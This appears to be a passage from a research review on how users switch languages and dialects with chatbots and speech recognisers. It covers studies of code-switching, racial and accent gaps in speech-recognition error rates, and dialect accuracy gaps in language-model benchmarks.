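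These users knew that the chatbot understood both languages because it had just used them. Most systems give no such signal. Bush and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yunjae Choi, Minha Lee and Sangsu Lee, in which multilingual users saw conversational agents as monolingual partners. The users avoided languages that they didn't expect the agent to understand, and changed how they spoke after it failed. They cared more about being understood when they mixed languages than about whether the agent mixed languages too.

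Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, tested how people's choice of language changes with the languages they expect a chatbot to know. For six weeks, 39 Korean university students practised spoken English with a chatbot, which presented itself to about half of them as knowing only English and to the rest as also speaking Korean. Students used some Korean in 22% of conversations with the English-only chatbot and 51% with the bilingual one. The bilingual version also had a button for marking a change of language, which may have encouraged switching. However, the students were practising English, so people without that goal might respond even more strongly to learning that a system knows their language.

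A system that replies in an unexpected language could therefore change what people write next. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova tested five leading models on conversations that changed language partway through. When the user switched from English to German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, the models switched too 89–99% of the time. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 did the same more than 95% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise kept replying in the other language. If people follow a chatbot's language as Parekh and colleagues' players did, some users of Claude Opus 4.5 may have kept writing in a language they had meant to stop using.

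### Speaking to an assistant in a second language

People who speak English as a second language also have to work around the limits of their English. *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 native English speakers with 16 native Mandarin speakers at a European university. Everyone used Google Assistant in English, on a phone and on a smart speaker, for tasks such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. The researchers presented the tasks as pictures so that the instructions wouldn't supply the words.

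Native speakers said they kept their commands short and clear because they expected the assistant to be limited. Mandarin speakers also tried to be understood, but they chose from the words they knew. One who didn't know the word "volume" asked the device to change the "voice" or "sound". This person also tried spelling out unfamiliar words, which didn't work.

Native speakers found the assistant slow to answer, while Mandarin speakers said it cut them off as they searched for a word, so they had to start again. Native speakers preferred the smart speaker, but Mandarin speakers preferred the phone because they could see on the screen what the assistant had heard and take their time over the answer.

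*Comparing Command Construction in Native and Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (Wu, Porcheron and colleagues, 2022) re-examines the recordings to see what the participants did. Both groups paused partway through commands, repeated themselves and over-pronounced words when the assistant didn't respond. Only the Mandarin speakers mixed in words from their first language, rehearsed commands aloud, or broke a task into simpler commands. They also paused for longer.

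The analysis describes examples and doesn't count how often each behaviour occurred. It also has no comparison with a human listener, and people speaking a second language rehearse and search for words with other people too. The recordings do show how much work goes into a command that looks trivial in the transcript.

### Why English?

Some people choose English because they expect better answers. In the Italian survey, respondents associated English with more reliable results, especially for generating images. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried another language. This 60% can't have compared the results themselves, so their choice must rest on reputation, habit or convenience.

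The largest study of language choice appears to support the idea that people choose the language in which they expect better answers. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that people in 227 countries and territories had in 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. Copilot users in Asia and Africa used English more than expected from the share of English speakers in the population, while those in Europe and the Americas used it less than expected. Daepp and Slaughter also compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on a multiple-choice exam in that language. Languages that scored below about 65 generally had less than a hundredth as much use as English. Above that score, use rose with performance.

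The way they chose their sample could produce part of that pattern. They took at most 250 users from each country, out of 54,841 in total. If half of all users wrote in English, a language spoken in only one country could reach at most:

250 ÷ 27,420 ≈ 0.9% of English use

Such a language would stay below 1% no matter how well the models handled it. Spanish and French don't face this limit because people speak them in many countries, and models also handle them well. Arabic is more convincing evidence because it was still rare even though it is the main language of about twenty countries.

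Education may also explain this pattern. Schoolwork was the leading use of Copilot in most countries, particularly poorer ones, and many schools in Africa and South Asia teach in English. A student in Nairobi with an assignment in English has good reason to ask about it in English, even if the chatbot's Swahili is perfect. In Italy, 57% of graduates used English with chatbots, compared with 38% of other respondents. Graduates know more English on average, but they may also have more work to do in it. Respondents often said they used English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some used English to practise it.

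Students who were more familiar with AI switched languages less. Bush and colleagues suggest that experienced users may have learned that English works better, but a student who wrote only in Papiamentu/o would also have switched less. The survey asked students whether they switch because they believe a chatbot performs better in certain languages, but Bush and colleagues report only an average that combines this answer with six others.

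Script and spelling probably also affect which language people use, though nobody seems to have measured how much. People often type Hindi in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling. Papiamentu/o has two spelling systems. Schools in Aruba teach it as a subject but use Dutch for other lessons, so students there may have had less practice writing it. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025), people preparing what to say in English typed notes to an AI helper. One used Chinese when the English words were too long. Participants always used English when they typed only keywords, but usually mixed it with their first language when they explained their reasoning. Their choice of language seems to have depended partly on what was quickest to type.

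Finally, the interface may leave people little choice. Cihan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Bilingual by default*, point out that voice assistants are designed for one language at a time and don't offer every function in every language. Someone whose language isn't supported has to use another one or go without, so their use of English isn't evidence that they prefer it.

### When does English get a better answer?

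English has little or no advantage over several widely used languages, but a large advantage over some others. *Language Matters* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on multiple-choice questions in six languages. The models had to reason either in English or in the language of the question.

| Language of question | Correct, reasoning in English | Correct, reasoning in that language |
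|---|---|---|
| English | – | 83.0% |
| Spanish | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Chinese | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Korean | 77.6% | 71.2% |
| Swahili | 48.8% | 35.3% |

If the model reasoned in English, Spanish speakers had nothing to gain from asking their questions in English. Reasoning in English raised the score for questions in Swahili by 13.5 points, but that score was still 34 points below the score for questions in English, so Swahili speakers had much to gain from switching.

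A test like this uses well-written questions in every language, whereas real users may write less clearly in English than at home. Whether they should switch depends on both:

gain from English = advantage in the test − accuracy lost by asking less clearly

If someone's weaker English lowers their results by 10 points, a Swahili speaker still does about 24 points better in English than in Swahili (34 − 10), but a Spanish speaker does about 11 points worse in English than in Spanish (−0.8 − 10).

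Newer models may have narrowed these gaps. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when conversations switched between English and German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, but developers have plenty of training text in those four languages. In the exam scores that Daepp and Slaughter used, five African languages averaged 41, compared with 65 for languages of Europe and the Americas. None of these studies tested Papiamentu/o, and a good score for a language's standard variety doesn't guarantee good answers in its dialects.

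English can be the wrong choice even when an AI system answers more exam questions correctly in English. Someone who needs a letter in Italian may do better to ask in Italian, and 45 respondents in the Italian survey said they choose a language based on which one they want the answer in. Users may also find it harder to spot mistakes in a second language. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* warns that a well-written complaint or application can contain false information that its sender can't detect.

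Some things are also hard to say in English. Cultural references, such as foods and holidays, made up 44% of the Korean that students used in Park and colleagues' study, and 78% when their partner claimed to know only English. The count is conservative because it excludes words such as "kimchi" that appear in English dictionaries. Using the Korean word didn't always work. One student mentioned eating cold noodles with *gyeoja* (mustard), and the chatbot started talking about *gyoja* (dumplings).

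The students in Curaçao and Aruba may face a similar problem. The topic that seems to have drawn them toward Papiamentu/o, the chatbot's weakest language, is one where that weakness matters most. When one student wrote in Papiamentu/o about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student switched to English to tell it, "Speak Papiamentu!"

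## How well do speech recognisers handle unadjusted speech, and does adjusting it help?

Speech recognisers are much more accurate than they were in 2020, but most still make more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans. Speaking at a normal pace rather than a fast one helps. Switching to standard English probably helps too, although the evidence comes from comparing different people.

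### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test. It used recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft to transcribe interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The speakers were talking to a person, so they had no reason to adjust their speech for a machine. Such conversation is also harder to transcribe than a short command to a voice assistant.

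The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The researchers had cut the interviews into clips of about 17 seconds. The error rate was above 50%, too high for a usable transcript, for 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

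Vocabulary didn't explain the gap. The vocabulary of Google's recogniser included at least 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five recognisers, the error rate was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The words were identical, so the difference must have come from how they sounded.

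Some of the gap between Black and white speakers could have come from the region or the recording equipment. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and one set of interviews with Black speakers was on cassette tape. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using high-quality recordings from a single state, Washington. It tested four commercial recognisers in 2022 on people reading single words in the sentence "write ___ today". The average error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, a much smaller gap. But there were only four speakers in each group, and people tend to speak more carefully when reading a word list than in an interview.

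### Have newer recognisers closed the gap?

The most thorough recent test is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* by Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), who ran nine recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences aloud. All nine made more errors for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table shows six of the recognisers, the last three of which pass the sound to a large language model, like those behind chatbots, to write the transcript.

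| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Between wav2vec2 (2020) and Qwen3-ASR (2026), the error rate fell by 80% for Black speakers and by 89% for white speakers. The gap shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, but the error rate for Black speakers was 1.6 times that for white speakers with wav2vec2 and three times with Qwen3-ASR. Both models were tested on the same recordings, so differences between speakers don't explain the change. However, the comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because wav2vec2 was trained on audiobooks and did badly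 on speech from phones.

Comparing Qwen3-ASR's error rate of 8.5% with the 35% of the commercial recognisers of 2020 would be misleading, because Qwen3-ASR was tested on sentences read aloud and the earlier systems on interviews. People speak more clearly when reading aloud, so an unknown part of the improvement comes from the easier task.

An error rate of 8.5% is still high enough to notice. If errors fell on words at random, a ten-word request would come out perfectly this often:

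white speakers: (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

Black speakers: (1 − 0.085)¹⁰ ≈ 41%

In practice, errors cluster, so both groups would probably get more error-free transcripts than this, but the difference in points still describes their experience better than the ratio does.

Whisper-large-v3, from OpenAI, has the smallest gap in error rates between Black and white speakers, and that gap could be due to chance. It is small partly because the model does badly for white speakers, whose error rate was more than three times as high as with Qwen3-ASR. A Black user would still be better off with Qwen3-ASR, despite its much larger gap. For this reason, Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside any ratio. Their own ratio compares the worst-served ethnic group with the best-served one, and Whisper-large-v3 looks unfair by that measure because its error rate for Asian speakers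 was only 3.3%.

In a second collection of recordings, Whisper-large-v3 also had a higher error rate for Indian accents (19.0%) than for American ones (7.5%). The gap was smaller for Qwen3-ASR, at 7.8% and 5.8%. Results for other accents are less consistent. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites evaluations in which Whisper was more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, but in Ginjala and colleagues' test, Australian accents produced fewer errors than American ones.

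Speech recognisers that do well on clean recordings may do worse with background noise. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly.

Spontaneous conversation is still much harder to recognise than speech read aloud. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on recordings of nurses talking to patients at home. Amazon's general-purpose recogniser had an average error rate of 59% and Whisper 84%, and both did better for white patients than for Black patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, reports median error rates for Amazon's recogniser of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. This 17-point gap is about as large as the one Koenecke and colleagues found in interviews. So recognisers have improved a great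 deal on speech read aloud, but it is much less clear that the gap has narrowed in ordinary conversation.

### Where the errors come from

A traditional recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model scores how well each possible word fits the sound, and the language model scores how likely the words are to occur together. The recogniser picks the transcript with the best combined score:

score = fit to the sound × likelihood of the words

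Newer recognisers merge the two steps, but they still weigh sound against likely wording.

Speakers of AAE, like casual speakers of other dialects, often drop the last consonant in a group, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a study of four ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest in which this was the most common cause of errors for AAE speakers. Scott and colleagues, who give the example of "test" coming out as "tess", also found errors where speakers pronounced "pen" like "pin", or kept a difference between "cot" and "caught" that many other Americans have lost.

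The surrounding words can help a recogniser interpret these pronunciations. If "a glass of cold water" sounds like "a glass of coal water", a good language model will rate "cold" as more likely. It can't help much when many words would fit, as in "write ___ today", or when the word is a name.

The same preference for likely wording works against AAE grammar. One of Koenecke and colleagues' speakers said "he a pastor", which standard English would put as "he's a pastor". The researchers measured how surprising each version was to GPT-2, an early language model, using a score called perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that could reasonably come next. The AAE version scored 305 and the standard version 67. A recogniser with similar preferences might therefore write "he's a pastor" even if the sound fits "he a pastor" slightly better. Its word error rate for this sentence would be:

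(1 substitution + 0 dropped + 0 inserted) ÷ 3 words spoken = 33%

"He is a pastor" would also have an error rate of 33%, this time for one inserted word. But if the person preparing the correct transcript had also changed the sentence to "he's a pastor", the error rate would be zero, and the results wouldn't show that the dialect had been lost. Researchers have to make many such choices. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, changed "gonna" to "going to" in both the human and the machine transcripts, so either form counted as correct.

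Grammar accounts for little of the overall gap, because AAE grammar is much rarer in speech than AAE pronunciation. A linguist went through 150 of the Black speakers' clips and found an average of 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar in every 47 words. If each feature of grammar caused one wrong word, that would add:

0.5 ÷ 47 ≈ 1 percentage point

The gap was 16 points. Grammar can still matter in individual sentences. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* cites a study that found more errors around habitual *be*, where changing one word can change the meaning.

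Large language models learn mostly from standard English, so recognisers that use them could be worse for AAE speakers. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that these recognisers widen racial gaps overall. But everyone read the same sentences, so the test measured how well the recognisers handled pronunciation and couldn't show what they do to AAE grammar.

Names are difficult for any recogniser because many are rare and often sound like a more common word. Koenecke and colleagues found that the commercial recognisers regularly transcribed "Humboldt", a county in California, as "humble". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical transcription, reports frequent errors even on "Sandy" and "Pennsylvania". People whose names are uncommon in the training data are likely to have more trouble. One diarist in Mengesha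 and colleagues' study suspected that programmers had included only "common non-ethnic names".

Recognisers can also add words that nobody said. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech were insertions of this kind. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a fluent error that is harder to spot than a garbled word. It also transcribed a sentence about an officer as "the 1st day of the", repeated several times. The smaller Whisper-medium made far fewer insertions on the same recordings, so a larger model doesn't always reduce this risk.

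### Does slowing down help?

Many people slow down for a voice assistant, but until recently nobody had shown that this helps. Song, Rojas and Pycha (2025), in *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, asked 21 people to say sentences such as "Alexa, I want you to spell tack" to an Amazon device. Each person said the same 120 test words at a normal pace and at a fast one, so differences between speakers in accent, voice or microphone can't explain any difference in recognition between the two paces.

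Alexa recognised easy words, which are common and sound like few others, about equally well at a normal pace (89.7%) and a fast pace (89.1%). For hard words, which are rare and sound like many others, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 59.8%. Song and colleagues compare this with an older experiment in which human listeners' accuracy on hard words fell only from 90% to 85%.

Song and colleagues found that hurrying makes recognition worse, and they suggest that their results help explain why people slow down for Alexa. People in their experiment said 4.4 syllables per second at their normal pace and 6.5 at the fast pace, about 50% faster. Nobody spoke more slowly than usual, whereas the Californians in the Echo experiment took about 10% longer over a sentence for Alexa than for a person. Song and colleagues' results therefore don't show that someone already speaking at a normal pace would gain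 by slowing down.

Slowing down too much may even make recognition worse. Song and colleagues cite research in which older recognisers made more errors on both very slow and very fast speech. This fits the worry that Oviatt's team had about over-clear speech. If they were right, a user could get stuck in a loop, exaggerating more after each error and so causing another. Human listeners in the older experiment recognised words equally well at a slow pace and a medium one.

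Long pauses could also cause errors. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence at a random point in each recording. When the silence was a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper-small's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. Whisper-large-v3's error rate rose sharply only with much longer silences, from 7.7% to 30.4% for English accents. Silence had little effect on Qwen3-ASR. These figures probably exaggerate the risk, because an artificial gap can fall in the middle of a word and a real pause wouldn't. Still, people pause more after an error, and with some recognisers that could cause more errors for the speakers who already have the most.

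Clear speech involves more than pace. In *Linguistic disparities in cross-language automatic speech recognition transfer from Arabic to Tashlhiyt*, Zellou and Lahrouchi (2024) had four people say words in Tashlhiyt, a language of southern Morocco. The speakers first talked as if to someone who was having trouble understanding them, then quickly and casually, as if to a friend. No commercial recogniser exists for Tashlhiyt, so the researchers used one for Arabic, which has similar sounds.

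The recogniser was more accurate when the same speakers spoke clearly, but clear speech helped less with words that have no vowels, such as *zdm* ("to collect wood"). Tashlhiyt has many such words and Arabic has none. In casual speech, the recogniser did about equally badly on words with and without vowels, so its accuracy on the two differed only when people spoke clearly.

The same could happen with dialects. If a recogniser was trained on few examples of a pronunciation, saying it slowly and distinctly may not help much, while speakers of the standard variety would benefit fully from enunciating. Recognition could then improve for everyone while the gap between dialects widened. The effect may be weaker between two dialects of English, though, because Tashlhiyt and Arabic are separate languages.

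### Does changing dialect help?

The most direct evidence that switching to standard English helps comes from Harris, Mgbahurike and Yang (2024), in *Modeling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*. They collected podcasts and had speakers of the dialects in them transcribe and label the audio. They then compared these transcripts with the output of three recognisers. The table shows the recognisers' word error rates.

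| Recogniser | AAE only | AAE and standard English | Standard English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 37.4% | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| HuBERT | 53.0% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 64.5% | 39.5% | 33.3% |

Speech recognisers made far fewer errors on speech that mixed African American English (AAE) with standard English than on speech in AAE alone. Georgia Tech (2024) described this result as better performance for speakers who code-switched.

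Simple averaging could produce the whole effect. Suppose that 80% of the words in the mixed recordings were in standard English, and that recognisers handled each dialect exactly as well there as in the other recordings. For Whisper, the expected error rate would be:

0.8 × 24.7% + 0.2 × 37.4% ≈ 27%

The same calculation gives 31% for HuBERT and 40% for wav2vec 2.0, very close to what Harris and colleagues found. They don't report how much of the mixed speech was in standard English, so 80% is a guess that happens to fit. If this reading is right, switching helps with the sentences a speaker switches to standard English, but not with those left in AAE.

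The comparison is also between different people. Those who switched may have had better microphones, talked about easier topics or had milder accents than those who didn't. Harris and colleagues add that some categories had more data than others and that code-switching was unevenly spread between men and women. The gender imbalance matters because Whisper had a higher error rate for men who spoke AAE (29%) than for women who did (23%). Podcasters who switch do it for their listeners, so they may change different features from someone trying to make Siri recognise their speech.

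Koenecke and colleagues' interviews show a similar pattern, with fewer errors for speakers who used less AAE. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few AAE features, and the median error rate for their clips was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, speakers used about four times as many AAE features, and the median was 38%. Here too, nobody recorded the same people in both dialects. The Princeville interviews were also the ones on cassette, which may have raised their error rate.

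These results don't show which part of the dialect a speaker would have to change. In the matched phrases, recognisers made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers on exactly the same words, which suggests that changing grammar, such as saying "she is working" instead of "she working", wouldn't be enough. To get most of the benefit, a speaker would probably have to change her pronunciation, which is harder to control and keep up.

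Slowing down might make some features of an AAE speaker's dialect less frequent. People leave out fewer consonants when they speak carefully, so she may say the *d* in "cold" without meaning to change dialect. Her vowels wouldn't necessarily change, though, and Scott and colleagues linked errors for African American speakers to vowels in particular.

In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a writer named Claudia describes having to change how she pronounces her own name for Siri. She said "Clow-dia" three times, but Siri recognised the name only when she switched to the American "Claw-dee-ah". She has since stopped using Siri.

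## How well do language models answer people who write in a dialect?

Language models usually answer questions written in a dialect of English slightly less well than questions in standard English. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced, the difference on a set of reasoning problems was about three percentage points. Some older models did much worse. A shopping chatbot usually failed when a question left out "is", as speakers of African American English (AAE) often do.

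A user's dialect can affect how a language model treats them, as well as whether its answer is right. Suppose a speaker of African American English (AAE) asks a chatbot, "This medicine safe with grapefruit?" The chatbot could give her a wrong answer, give her the right answer in a condescending tone, or make her explain what she means first. If an employer used the same model to sort job applications, the model could score her as less intelligent because of how she writes. Researchers test for these failures separately because a model that avoids one may not avoid the others.

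### How researchers write the test questions

To measure a dialect gap, researchers need pairs of questions that differ only in dialect. They can get these pairs in four ways, each of which can produce misleading results.

The cheapest way to produce dialect text is with a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules to standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is always studying". One rule turns it into "She always studying", and the full set of rules for African American English (AAE) turns it into "She always be studying". The rules come from eWAVE, an atlas of English grammar that linguists compiled from spontaneous speech. The atlas doesn't cover vocabulary or spelling, which matter more in writing.

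Multi-VALUE also uses rare features too often. It applies a feature 30% of the time when the atlas lists that feature as rare, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025). For *DialectLLM*, native speakers judged how common each feature is in what users write, and their answers matched the atlas only 34% of the time. The speakers also found text made from the atlas exaggerated and old-fashioned. One Irish English example, which a language model wrote by following the atlas's rules, was "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?"

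Researchers can instead ask a language model to translate the questions into dialect. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, giving it three examples of each dialect. The translations read more smoothly than Multi-VALUE's, but language models tend to exaggerate dialect features. If a translation garbles a question, the wrong answers it causes will look like a dialect gap.

Paying speakers to rewrite the questions avoids most of these problems. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to produce a test called ReDial. Rewriters can still change more than the dialect, for example by making a formal question casual.

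The last option is authentic text, usually tweets. People really wrote these, but not to a chatbot, and most tweets have no right answer to check a model's response against. None of the four methods shows how often people send chatbots messages like these.

### Accuracy on reasoning problems

ReDial has 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning, each in standard English and in AAE. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no information was missing. Lin and colleagues ran the test in late 2024.

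In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test with newer models, but also corrected mistakes in the questions, removed duplicates and made it multiple choice, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. All the models in the table have since been superseded.

| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original ReDial, 2024** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
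| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| o1 (always reasons first) | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| **Revised ReDial, 2026** | | | |
| GPT-5.5, told not to reason | 63.3% | 59.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen-3, larger version, reasoning | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, reasoning | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |

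GPT-4o's gap of 11.6 points comes mostly from one kind of problem. The planning problems list the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come first, and ask for the shortest total time. GPT-4o solved 78% of these in standard English and only 31% in AAE. They make up 240 of the 1,216 problems, so they account for:

47.1 × 240 ÷ 1,216 ≈ 9.3 of the 11.6 points

On everything else, its gap was about 3 points. When Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on the AAE planning problems more than doubled, to 66%, while its score on the standard ones hardly changed. Perhaps it already reasoned through the standard versions without the prompt, but reasoned too little on the AAE versions. GPT-5.5 didn't have this weakness. With reasoning, it solved 96% of Yang's planning problems in standard English and 93% in AAE.

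A smaller gap remained when Yang tested eight models with and without reasoning, and all 16 overall scores were lower in African American English (AAE) than in standard English. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, 12.0% of answers were wrong in AAE and 8.9% in standard English, so an AAE speaker would get about a third more wrong answers to the same questions. But whether GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering affected its accuracy about nine times as much as the dialect did, so AAE speakers using it with reasoning would get far fewer wrong answers to these problems than standard English speakers using it without.

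### Why some studies report much larger gaps

Gupta and colleagues translated 12 tests into African American English (AAE) and Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They then gave the tests to five models from around 2024, all since superseded. This table shows how much DeepSeek-V3's accuracy changed when the questions were in AAE.

| Test | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
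| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| School maths | −28.7 | −6.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to | −26.9 | −36.9 |
| Whether a film review is positive | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| Writing short Python programs | −0.6 | +12.2 |

The largest drops may come more from the translations than from the dialect. A typical sentence in a pronoun test is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the model has to work out what "it" means. A translator who changes the pronoun, or the words that give the answer away, can make the question impossible to answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 55% on this test in four of the five dialects, little better than guessing between two options. One of the four was Chicano English, which has few obligatory differences from standard grammar, so the dialect seems unlikely to explain such a low score.

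The 12-point advantage for AAE in programming is just as suspicious. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned before answering, its AAE score barely changed but its standard English score fell from 86% to 74%, so something seems to have gone wrong with the standard English test.

Native speakers checked 120 of the translations and rated them above 6 out of 7 on average for preserving meaning, but a general sample can miss a problem that affects only one test. Gupta and colleagues also threw out translations that were nearly identical to the original, which excludes the many sentences that would look the same in either dialect. The gaps they measured therefore apply to heavily dialectal questions, not to everything a dialect speaker might ask.

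Pan and colleagues report drops of up to about 20%, which come from a different choice. They used Multi-VALUE to convert three multiple-choice tests into six dialects, and gave them to three small models that have since been superseded. Their headline figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On a test of general knowledge called MMLU, the two ways of counting give very different results:

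| Model and dialect | Change on all questions | Change on questions it got right in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Singaporean English | 0.0 | −21.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Singaporean English | −2.8 | −11.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AAE | −2.3 | −7.7 |

Gemma-2B answered only 34% of the questions correctly in standard English, and the same share in Singaporean English. Each question had four options, so many of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and rewording the questions changed which guesses were lucky. Its answers changed from right to wrong on about 7% of all the questions and from wrong to right on another 7%, but the last column counts only the changes from right to wrong.

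Pan and colleagues argue that the clearest evidence that a model serves people unequally is a question it can answer in one dialect but not in another. That's true of any single question, but a dialect speaker's overall loss also depends on the questions the model answers correctly only in the dialect. After subtracting those gains, GPT-4o-mini's losses are about 1 to 2 points in AAE and 2 to 3 in Singaporean English, depending on the test.

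The biggest drop in their table of all questions, 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini in Chicano English, is also misleading. Multi-VALUE changed only 6,772 of the Chicano English questions, and the paper compares the score on these with the score on all 11,672 standard ones. The paper's other figures imply that the gap on the same questions was at most about 3 points:

65.4% correct ÷ 0.952 of earlier right answers kept = at most 68.7% in standard English

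With these corrections, the studies disagree much less than their headlines suggest. In AAE, most of the losses that can't be traced to an obvious fault are between 1 and 6 points.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

A few grammatical rules cause much of the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues applied rules one at a time and identified three of the most harmful: using "y'all", leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's a store on the corner". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for 64–85% of the accuracy lost in the American dialects they examined. This calculation has the same selection problem as their headline figure, but it suggests that developers might close much of the gap by training on a short list of constructions.

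People rewriting text in a dialect make changes that rules like Multi-VALUE's can't capture. Lin and colleagues found that converting text to African American English (AAE) with as many rules as possible still lowered accuracy less than using AAE written by speakers. Multi-VALUE may therefore understate the accuracy gap, although it overuses rare features. In one failure, a rewritten problem included the words "you gon' write a python function" and the function's name, but GPT-4o treated this as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name.

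Some of the rewriters' changes may not be dialect. One rewriter replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", a vaguer phrase that speakers of standard English also use. The words that best distinguished the AAE problems from the originals included "up" and "gotta", which are common in casual English everywhere. ReDial doesn't include a casual standard English version of the problems, which would show how much of the gap comes from informality.

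Unfamiliar spelling is another possible cause. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and unusual words break into more of them. "Building" might be one token, while "buildin'" might be three. Yang found that tweets in AAE needed slightly more tokens per word than standard versions of the same tweets. But text that Multi-VALUE had converted into Indian or Singaporean English took fewer tokens than the standard original, even though Pan's team generally found the largest losses in those two dialects. Yang also made nine models read ReDial one character at a time, which removes the difference in how words split. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way words split into tokens doesn't explain it.

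Typing errors also make text unfamiliar, but they lower accuracy less than AAE does. In Yang's tests, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while scrambling some of the letters or translating the problem into another language lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse on AAE than on misspelled standard English that was equally hard for them to predict.

Yang also looked for signs of the gap in training by calculating how learning from a given problem would change a model's internal settings. The standard and AAE versions of one problem should change them in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the two versions scored 0.35 on average, lower than two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). The score may mainly reflect how odd the text looks, since deleting 15% of the letters from a standard problem gave almost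 the same result (0.36).

During post-training, developers use reward models to score a language model's answers so that it can learn to give better ones. Eight of the ten reward models that Yang tested scored the same correct answer differently depending on the dialect of the question. The differences were small, and they favoured standard English in programming but AAE in planning.

Yang concludes that dialect bias builds up at every stage of making a model. Yang found differences at each stage but didn't train any models, so the study can't show which differences cause the wrong answers.

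### Service from a shopping chatbot

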